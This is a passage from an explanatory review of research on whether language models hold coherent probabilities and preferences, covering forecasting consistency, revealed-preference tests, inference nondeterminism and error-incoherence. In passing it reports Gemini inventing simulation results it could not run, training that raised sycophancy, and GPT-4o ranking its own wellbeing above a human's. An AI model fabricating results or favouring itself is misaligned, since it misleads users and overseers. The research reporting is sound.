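Paleka and colleagues had earlier tested models on questions from forecasting websites and on questions generated from news articles. A language model turned these into groups of logically related questions, and the model being tested answered each question separately. The researchers then checked the answers against ten consistency rules. The table shows how often o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, broke five of them.

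| Rule | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Rewording A doesn't change P(A) | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 27% | 18% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

These rates already allow for some noise. Paleka and colleagues also measured the profit of someone betting against the forecaster, but in a kind of market where errors near 0 and 1 cost more. If the forecaster gives an event a probability of p and its opposite a probability of q, then

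violation = −2 ln (√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q))

Probabilities of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite score 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for breaking a rule. Probabilities of 89% and 1% score 0.057, although both totals are ten points away from 100%. The heavier penalty makes sense because giving the opposite 1% implies that the event is 99% likely, and an 11% risk of failure is very different from a 1% risk. Andrews and Sarkar's measure would score both pairs 0.05.

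By that measure, o1-mini often did far worse than GPT-OSS-120B, which averaged 0.002, but the tasks were very different. The stock prompts contained 60 numbers from which a model could estimate every probability, while a question about an election contains nothing so definite.

More consistent forecasters were again more accurate, with a correlation of 0.49 to 0.85 depending on the measure and the source of the questions. Consistency with the rule about conditional probability, in the last row of the table, was one of the best predictors of accuracy. Consistency with the rule about an event and its opposite predicted accuracy fairly well on the website questions but not on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues tested only a small selection of forecasters, and part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

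### What counts as one agent

Both studies compared answers from separate sessions, and it isn't obvious that these answers belong to a single agent. Suppose one economist gives a Democratic victory a probability of 50% and another gives it 45%. Both can be coherent. But if an interviewer asks the first how likely a Democrat is to win and the second how likely anyone else is to win, the answers will be 50% and 55%, the same incoherent pair that Filbry and colleagues got from Gemini. Andrews recommends giving a model one fixed role for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that different roles should share a set of probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar kept the role fixed, but no session had access to another's answers.

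Models contradict themselves much less when they can see their other answers. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost vanished when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, and the rest was no larger than rounding would produce. Filbry and colleagues tested three models on 30 groups of related questions. In separate chats, the models broke the rules more than half the time in almost every category. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no picture of the world that carries over from one chat to the next.

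Their contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. They counted every mismatch, however small, so some of the violations in separate chats may be sampling noise. One pair of supposedly equivalent questions asked whether courts would "block" or "strike down" restrictions on postal ballots, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. And a model that has just answered 50% can subtract that from 100% to get its next answer, without having a settled view of the election.

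GPT-OSS-120B is more naturally described as one system with a stable but incoherent set of probabilities than as a group of forecasters who disagree, so the comparison with two economists doesn't fit it very well. Economists who disagree will give different answers to the same question. When Andrews and Sarkar asked the model each question five times, 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs, but these answers were still inconsistent with one another. Averaging the runs reduced incoherence only modestly.

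### Coherence and next-token prediction

Training may contribute to these contradictions. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves that even a perfect next-token predictor can be incoherent across contexts. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and believers write 70% of the text in one style and 30% in another. A perfect predictor then gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in the first style and 0.3 in the second. If the model trades at those probabilities, a bookmaker can buy a ticket from it for 30 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, sell it an identical ticket for 70 cents, and keep the 40-cent difference whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model wouldn't remove the incoherence, because the prediction is already perfect.

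Style is evidence about who wrote a text, so one could argue that the predictor isn't making an error, and Dragonevskiy accepts this. But a user's choice of language or format is not evidence about whether a claim is true, so an assistant shouldn't treat it as such. The result supports the view that models only look irrational, because the incoherence here follows directly from generative rationality. However, it can't fully explain the incoherent stock forecasts, because those 14 questions were worded almost identically.

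Dragonevskiy also tested small open models, asking some questions in Russian and others in English. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but its typical incoherence was 0.43 to 0.48 on mountain heights and river lengths. A model that was certain of both a claim and its denial would score 0.5, the maximum.

### Responding to new evidence

Probabilities should also change coherently as evidence comes in. Filbry and colleagues tested this with ProteinWorld, a set of puzzles about invented proteins. The prompt gave the models every formula they needed, so each puzzle had a single correct answer under Bayes' rule. In one puzzle, four proteins were equally likely at the start, and a measurement effectively ruled out two of them. The measured result was about 29 times as probable for one of the remaining proteins as for the other, so their probabilities should have been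 97% and 3%. Gemma 4 31B gave 64% and 36% when it answered without a chain of thought, but exactly the right answer when it used one.

Without a chain of thought, all five models did much worse than an ideal Bayesian reasoner. By the end, the probability they gave the true answer was on average more than 30 percentage points lower than the ideal reasoner's. With reasoning switched on, the newer models did almost as well as the ideal reasoner on the simpler puzzles.

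A harder version had no exact solution and required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this but couldn't run code, so it invented the results and gave one protein a probability of 85% when the correct figure was 26%. Once it had access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and answered 27%. Gemma noticed that it couldn't run code and tried to approximate the answer instead. In these puzzles the stronger models understood Bayes' rule well enough, and their errors came from the calculations or, in Gemini's case, from a hallucination.

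### Whether a sure loss is irrational

Nobody bets against chatbots in this way, and a person with incoherent credences could refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that a bookmaker who took the other side of every bet would give her a guaranteed gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech Book". The possibility of such gains seems to be as good a reason to call incoherence rational as the possibility of losses is to call it irrational.

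A better reading is that the bets only expose an existing contradiction. Frank Ramsey, who introduced the argument in the 1920s, and de Finetti both regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. In the stock example, the two narrow tickets together pay exactly what the wide one pays, so the model's prices of $78.33 for the pair and $81.67 for the wide ticket conflict even if no one trades.

Perfect coherence is too much to ask of anyone. A true mathematical statement has a probability of 1, but a person who has no idea whether it is true might reasonably give it 0.5. Dragonevskiy notes that checking a large set of linked claims for coherence is, in general, NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. This excuses failures that would take enormous computation to avoid, but not simple ones such as giving an event and its opposite probabilities that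 add up to 110%.

Coherence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% tomorrow would be perfectly coherent. In Dragonevskiy's tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored close to zero for incoherence on the main measure, but it gave almost every claim a probability near 0 or 1, so part of its apparent coherence was overconfidence.

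People are incoherent too, and none of these studies gave people the same questions, so they can't show that models are worse. The two may be incoherent in different ways, since most people get the Linda problem wrong even with both options in front of them, whereas GPT-OSS-120B became nearly coherent once it could see all the questions together.

### Training for coherence

Andrews proposes using results like de Finetti's to test and train models without answer labels. A program generates events with known logical relations, prompts the model for their probabilities, and computes the largest sure profit from betting against those probabilities. Because the theorem holds in both directions, a profit of zero means those probabilities are fully coherent. The method works even for events far in the future. Andrews and Sarkar applied it to stock returns two, five and ten years ahead and found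 an average incoherence of 0.007 to 0.008.

Pres and colleagues suggest adding a score for consistency to ordinary training:

objective = usual objective + λ × consistency score

The consistency score could be 0 if two related answers agree and −1 if they conflict, with λ setting how much weight the score gets. The usual objective would remain because, without it, a model could avoid contradictions by never committing to anything.

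Dragonevskiy's experiments confirm the danger. When he trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a penalty equal to a bookmaker's profit, two of four runs failed, either by giving everything a probability of 50% or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts. He then added a penalty for inaccuracy on known facts and ran the training ten times. Typical incoherence between claims and their denials was 0.0015, compared with 0.28 for models trained only on the factual questions. Accuracy on new facts was about the same, at 85% and 83%. The accuracy penalty alone had reduced incoherence to 0.12, so the bookmaker penalty accounted for only part of the improvement. With a larger model, one run in four still lost much of its accuracy.

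*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's probabilities change when it answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. The model's own earlier answers aren't new evidence, so its probabilities shouldn't drift in any predictable direction. They did at first, then settled. Fine-tuning reduced the drift without making the models less accurate.

It is less clear whether such gains carry over to new kinds of question. Paleka and colleagues built a system that corrected GPT-4o mini's forecasts by comparing them with its forecasts on related questions. The corrected forecasts followed the rules the system checked, but they didn't reliably follow other rules better or become more accurate. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on consistent examples generalised poorly to new cases,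 so the researchers switched to reinforcement learning with a reward for consistency. According to Pres and colleagues, Africa and Mani found that training for consistency can increase sycophancy in models built to study such problems.

Training for accuracy may be safer. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for forecasting real events correctly. After this training, the model broke fewer of Paleka and colleagues' rules, although the training had not targeted consistency.

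## Whether a model's choices reveal stable preferences

Economists call decisions rational if a single utility function could explain them all, and by that standard language models can look more rational than people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 thousands of budgets to spend and found that its choices were almost perfectly consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utility functions to models' choices between 500 states of the world. The functions fit larger models' choices better.

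### Money pumps and budgets

The most basic requirement is transitivity. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea violates it and is open to a money pump. Suppose she has a glass of juice and will pay a cent for any swap she likes. A trader gives her coffee for the juice and a cent, tea for the coffee and a cent, and then juice for the tea and a cent. She has her juice back but is three cents poorer, and the trader can start again. A money pump is the equivalent of a Dutch book for preferences. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues, who observed in 2025 that a trader could exploit language models' intransitive preferences in this way.

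Budgets allow a more demanding test, because each purchase also shows what the buyer turned down. Suppose a model buys the following amounts of two goods at two different sets of prices:

| Prices | Amounts bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 | 10 | 8 |

Each time, the model spent 10 when it could have bought the other bundle for 8. The first purchase implies that it prefers the first bundle, and the second purchase implies the opposite, so no utility function on which more is better can explain both. A trader could buy each bundle for 8 at one set of prices and sell it to the model for 10 at the other, for a total profit of 4 on sales of 20.

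The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out such conflicts. If a buyer's choices imply, directly or through a chain of purchases, that she prefers bundle X to bundle Y, she must never buy Y when X costs less. Afriat's theorem says that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could explain them. For choices that break the rule, an efficiency index measures by how much:

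efficiency index = the largest e at which the conflicts disappear, if a rejected bundle counts as affordable only when it costs less than e × the amount spent

In the example, the index is 8/10, or 0.8. The buyer behaves like someone with consistent tastes who wastes up to a fifth of her money.

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 100 points to divide between two goods at 25 different sets of prices, and repeated this 100 times for each of four pairs of goods. They also ran the experiment on people. The table gives the average efficiency index.

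| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with reworded prices | GPT-3.5 with 11 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated buyers who chose at random violated GARP. But GPT-3.5's consistency depended heavily on the wording. It fell when prices given as "1 point = X units" were rewritten as "Y points = 1 unit", even though the budgets were the same. People also became less consistent after such changes, but the model's scores fell further. Chen and colleagues suggest that in unfamiliar formats the model relied on common phrases, such as a "50-50 split" when dividing points and "all or nothing" when choosing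 from a list.

Even the original scores may reflect a rule of thumb rather than preferences. The researchers fitted essentially the same utility function to all four pairs of goods:

U = (α × x^ρ + (1 − α) × y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here x and y are the amounts of the two goods, α is the weight on the first, and ρ governs how readily the buyer switches to whichever good is cheaper. The estimates for people varied with the goods. For example, people gave their own payoff a weight of 0.735 against a stranger's. GPT-3.5's α was between 0.50 and 0.52 for every pair, and its ρ was between 0.46 and 0.52. A buyer who divided the points in proportion to the two exchange rates in the prompt would have an α and ρ of exactly 0.5. If a point bought three units of meat or one of tomatoes, this buyer would spend 75 points on meat and 25 on tomatoes. This rule satisfies GARP perfectly, even though it doesn't depend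 on how much the buyer likes either good.

### Rankings of 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues asked for preferences over a much wider range of things. Their 500 outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world they would prefer, repeating each question with the options in both orders. Because the answers varied, the researchers gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities with mean μ and variance σ²:

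P(the model picks x over y) = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) / √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If x's mean is one point higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random between each pair. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict these models' choices from their activations almost as well as from the fitted utilities, which suggests that the rankings are not just a product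 of curve-fitting. They concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

### Choices between gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility when its preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: it can compare any two options, if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle.
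- Continuity: if it ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to one that might yield B, when the two gambles are otherwise identical.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on these axioms. Models that wrote out their reasoning satisfied the axioms more often. The researchers called the use of non-reasoning models in economic settings "fundamentally ungrounded". With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, chose between gambles and sure sums almost entirely by expected value. Choosing this way means taking a 10% chance of $100, worth $10 on average, over a certain $5.

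Reasoning didn't make all of Qwen3-4B's answers sensible. The model usually gave a lower price for selling an object than for buying it. If it acted on those prices, a trader could sell it a mug at the higher price, buy the mug back at the lower one and keep the difference. People tend to set higher prices for selling than for buying, which can make them miss a good trade but doesn't expose them to this kind of money pump. Qwen3-4B also set lower compensation for longer delays in payment. When Tak and colleagues told it to act as though it were afraid, it refused nearly every gamble.

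Some of these tests also depend on the assumption that a model cares about the prizes. Qwen3-8B was offered a choice between $20 and $30. Its chain of thought mentioned that an AI can't receive money and went back and forth at length, and its final answer was "Indifferent". That answer is defensible for a program with no use for money, though it would be absurd from a person.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested how twelve models choose without any reasoning. Each model had to pick an investment portfolio with a single token, given each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). All twelve consistently favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. Eleven scored between 0.957 and 1 for transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

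The same models did badly on two tests of whether irrelevant details affected their choices. In one, the two portfolios were identical, so a model with no position bias would give each a probability of 50% and score 1. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, meaning they nearly always picked the option in one particular position. Buchanan and Foster removed this bias from the transitivity scores by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Mazeika and colleagues also combined both orders. The high transitivity scores therefore apply to choices averaged over two presentations, not to the single presentation a user sees.

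The other test added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the first two. This shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of the original portfolios over the other:

score = 2 / (1 + the factor by which the odds change)

The scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.12 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, but if a model first chose one portfolio 99.9% of the time, it would still choose it 98.5% of the time after a change that large. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, which matters mostly when a model has only a slight preference between two options.

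All twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. The researchers fitted this utility function, with returns and standard deviations in percentage points:

utility = expected return − β × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

A higher β means more aversion to risk. If one portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 12% and 35%, the fitted functions imply that Qwen3 14B (β = 0.003) would prefer the riskier one and Ministral 3 8B (β = 0.011) the safer one. An investor's portfolio could therefore depend on which company's chatbot she asked, and it might also depend on whether the chatbot reasoned before answering. The Qwen3 models in this study were risk-averse when they answered immediately, whereas Qwen3-4B was close to neutral when it reasoned in Tak and colleagues' experiment. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison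 is only suggestive.

### Whether preferences carry over to new cases

If a model prefers A to B, it should normally still prefer A after A gets better. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this principle to test whether the preferences Mazeika and colleagues had found would hold in slightly different cases. They took 100 of the original outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, giving seven versions ordered from worst to best. The instructions to Claude gave the example of varying a generator's quality from poor to excellent. The researchers then asked models to choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair.

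A coherent model should choose each rung of a ladder over a given statement at least as often as the rung before it. The table gives the percentage of ladder–statement combinations that passed this test, and how often the models picked the better of two rungs from the same ladder.

| Model | Picked the better rung, without reasoning | Passed, without reasoning | Passed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
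| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 98.6% | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 97.7% | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4% | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8% | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The average pass rate across all 16 model configurations was 59.5%. The models could nearly always tell which rung was better, so the failures weren't due to unclear ladders. A model might prefer A to B, prefer an improved A to the original, and yet choose B over the improved A. Mazeika and colleagues couldn't have found this kind of cycle because their outcomes included few such variations. Reasoning helped five of the six models in the table but made GLM-4.5 Hybrid less consistent.

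Win rates mostly rose with the rungs, but a single small dip is enough for a ladder to fail the test. However, a ladder passes if its win rate never changes, as it would for a model that ignored the differences between rungs. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but also unusually flat win rates. Flat win rates may be coherent if the comparison statements were much better or worse than every rung, but we can't tell from the pass rate alone whether that was the reason or the model was indifferent to the improvements.

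Ajayi and colleagues found that models were least consistent on religion and personal freedom, and suggested that the models were reproducing disagreements in their training data. That explanation would fit the view that models only look irrational. However, the set had only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

### Whether models work for what they prefer

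A person who strongly prefers one charity to another might work harder at a bake sale for the one they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for a similar effect in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues did. The outcomes were either policies or lives saved, whether of people of various nationalities or religions or of animals of various species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

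The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The researchers presented each task as a competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The outcome was among those the model had ranked highest in one version of the prompt and among the lowest in the other. Three language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers ran similar comparisons for other changes to the prompt. A win rate of 50% would mean that a change had no effect.

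| What the researchers compared | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome and a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard and no appeal | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" and calling it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause and no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models' essays were no better when 1,000 human lives were at stake than when nothing was, and letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

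A simple appeal to try harder improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best whatever the prize, as a good assistant arguably should. An agent that wanted the preferred outcome and believed the prompt would have made that effort unasked. Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore the sponsor entirely, because promises of harmful outcomes made their work worse. Training to avoid harm could explain that response without any wider concern for outcomes.

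A model's preferences may affect its advice more than its effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

### What a fitted utility function predicts

These results are compatible because a utility function can fit a fixed set of choices very well and still predict little else. Mazeika and colleagues estimate two numbers for each outcome, or 1,000 for 500 outcomes. They tested the function on new pairs, but they had already estimated the utility of every outcome in those pairs. The function can therefore predict whether a model will choose a parrot over property rights for AIs, but it contains no number for a healthier parrot. Predicting a choice involving a healthier parrot requires the further assumption that the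 model values health in parrots and applies that value consistently.

The fit shows that a model ranks a particular set of sentences in a stable way when someone asks it to choose between them, since random answers would give many more cycles and could not predict choices in new pairs. Expected utility theory also assumes that an agent acts to bring about the outcomes it prefers. Forced-choice questions can't test this because nothing happens after the model answers "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues call most of their data stated preferences, as opposed to preferences revealed by action.

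This matters for whether the models are irrational. If a person said she would much rather save 1,000 lives than have a new road, but made no extra effort when she could help save them, she would seem insincere or weak-willed. Both descriptions assume that she has a preference and fails to act on it. If a model's ranking guides only its answers to questions about ranking, it is less clear that the model has a preference that the rest of its behaviour could violate. The ladder experiment is harder to explain away like this, because the conflicting answers were all responses to the same kind of question.

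### Coherent but objectionable preferences

Consistency also says nothing about whether a preference is a good one. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between different numbers of lives saved in different countries and fitted a curve for each:

utility of saving N people = a × ln N + b

Because a and b could differ by country, the researchers could calculate how many people in one country the model valued as much as a given number in another. They estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These preferences can be perfectly transitive. Andrews points out that a fully coherent model has some set of credences and some utility function, but "both could be terrible".

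Zhou and Ackerman's results are somewhat reassuring, because rankings of this kind didn't lead any of the models they tested to work harder for one nationality than another. But they didn't test the most capable models, and a model that helps to allocate medical aid could do harm through its choices alone.

Developers can change such preferences with further training. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0045 and then measured 0.00456 on portfolios not used in training. A second version, trained towards 0.0001, measured 0.000087. Both versions also lost almost all their position bias. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias. In both studies the researchers had to choose the target themselves, because a model trained towards the opposite preferences could be just as coherent.

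## Whether more capable models are more consistent

Many of the inconsistencies in earlier studies came from models that developers have since replaced. GPT-4, for example, ranked the statements about Linda correctly in only six runs out of ten. If inconsistency disappears as models improve, it is poor evidence that language models in general are irrational. So far, more capable models are clearly more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes vary between attempts about as much as before, or more.

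### The same question ten times

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, took 719 hypotheses from business journals and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each was true. They did this with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and again with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. An answer counted as correct if it matched the published finding. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

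| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76.5% | 80% |
| Hypotheses right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Hypotheses with both right and wrong answers | 19.8% | 13.2% |

Cicek and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5 mini gave at least one wrong answer on more than a quarter of the hypotheses. But on about half of these it was wrong all ten times, which is consistent. Over a year, the share of hypotheses with mixed answers fell by a third, while the share with ten wrong answers didn't change.

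These steady errors fairly clearly come from a habit of answering "true" whatever the facts. When a study had not supported a hypothesis, GPT-5 mini was right only 16.4% of the time. An overall accuracy of 80% is possible only if at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%. The habit looks like sycophancy, but "true" is also a sensible guess for anyone who knows that journals mostly publish supported hypotheses.

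### Why identical prompts get different answers

Sampling is the main reason for mixed answers, but not the only one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that commercial models' answers still vary at temperature zero, when the program always picks the most probable token.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, it gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

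A language model performs a huge number of such sums for every token, and the order of addition can depend on how busy the server is. Providers usually process several customers' prompts in one batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The same batch can give the same result every time, but a user can't control who else sends a prompt at that moment.

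A tiny rounding difference usually has no effect on the text, but it can change which word a model picks when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show two runs that were identical up to a certain word. One run then gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The runs picked different words, and their text differed from that point on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of noise was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

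Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the 16-bit numbers that most systems use, one reasoning model's accuracy on a small set of competition problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12 set-ups. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it was about one point. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation fell to zero on the competition problems and 0.12 points on the larger set. Reasoning models varied more than the others on the competition problems because a long chain of thought has more near-ties between possible next tokens, where two runs can diverge. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) warns that many tests of language models still rely on the assumption that temperature zero gives one fixed answer.

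Engineers can remove this variation by making the order of addition independent of the batch. According to *The Unseen Variable*, Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large Qwen3 model and got 80 different answers. With a fixed order, all 1,000 were identical. Fixing the order makes the model run slower, by an average of about 34% according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). LMSYS's software can also repeat sampled answers exactly if the user supplies a seed, a number that fixes the random draws.

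However, identical answers don't show that a model has a settled view. If it gives two birthdays almost the same probability, exact arithmetic will make it repeat one of them every time, which hides that it was guessing. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference altogether. Exact arithmetic also does little to prevent contradictions between answers to different questions. GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts, for example, barely changed between runs but still contradicted one another.

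### Steady errors and varying errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error varies between attempts. They split the error in two:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its attempts scatter around that average. Statisticians normally apply this split to a model they train several times, but Hägele and colleagues applied it to repeated attempts by one trained model. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time.

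The researchers used three versions of the measure and got similar results with each. The table applies the simplest version, which is based on the Brier score, to an invented question with four options, where A is correct.

| Ten answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
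| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The models in the second and third rows are equally accurate, but the one in the second row tends to give the same wrong answer when it errs. The model in the last row is by far the best and also has the highest error-incoherence.

Despite its name, error-incoherence has little to do with whether a model's probabilities are coherent. A model that always gave both an event and its opposite a probability of 70% would have incoherent probabilities, but its error-incoherence would be zero because its answers never changed.

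Scattered answers can also come from reasonable doubt. A model that is 40% sure of A and has no preference among the other options will produce the third row if it samples its answers. Hägele and colleagues allowed for this by asking the leading models for a probability for every option. A model that gave A 40% on every attempt would then have no variance, so stable doubt can't explain the scatter they found.

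They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, so the results describe models several generations old. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times. On the science and general knowledge questions, they also changed the example questions in the prompt, so the variance on those questions includes sensitivity to context as well as sampling.

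### Longer reasoning

The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more their errors varied. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 changed its answer to a two-option question about disconnection on almost every attempt.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher among the longer ones, meaning that their mistakes were more varied.

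*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that this may reflect the questions rather than the models. A long argument can lead to almost any of the options, while a short one can make only a few look plausible. The experiment can't rule out this explanation. Either way, a user has the same reason to ask again after an unusually long chain of thought.

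Increasing a model's reasoning budget had the opposite effect, though a weaker one. It improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because it left more room to find and correct mistakes. A model that reasons for longer than usual within a fixed budget may instead be doing so because the question is difficult for it.

### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion weights. They grouped the general knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough guide to difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but the error-incoherence of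 Meta's Llama 3 models didn't rise with size on the hardest general knowledge questions.

The result was clearer in a toy experiment, where the researchers trained tiny networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

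Hägele and colleagues also cite a survey in which some people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. The survey had only 11 raters and didn't measure behaviour, so it is better evidence of people's impressions than of how intelligence relates to coherence.

Theory predicts that averaging several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. The researchers found this when they collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question. For the model in the third row of the table, averaging eight attempts would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.09 and error-incoherence from 60% to 16%. It would help the model in the second row much less, because a vote among its answers would usually pick B. Averaging is also impractical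 for agents when their actions can't be undone, such as deleting a customer's files.

### Whether a share of error can mislead

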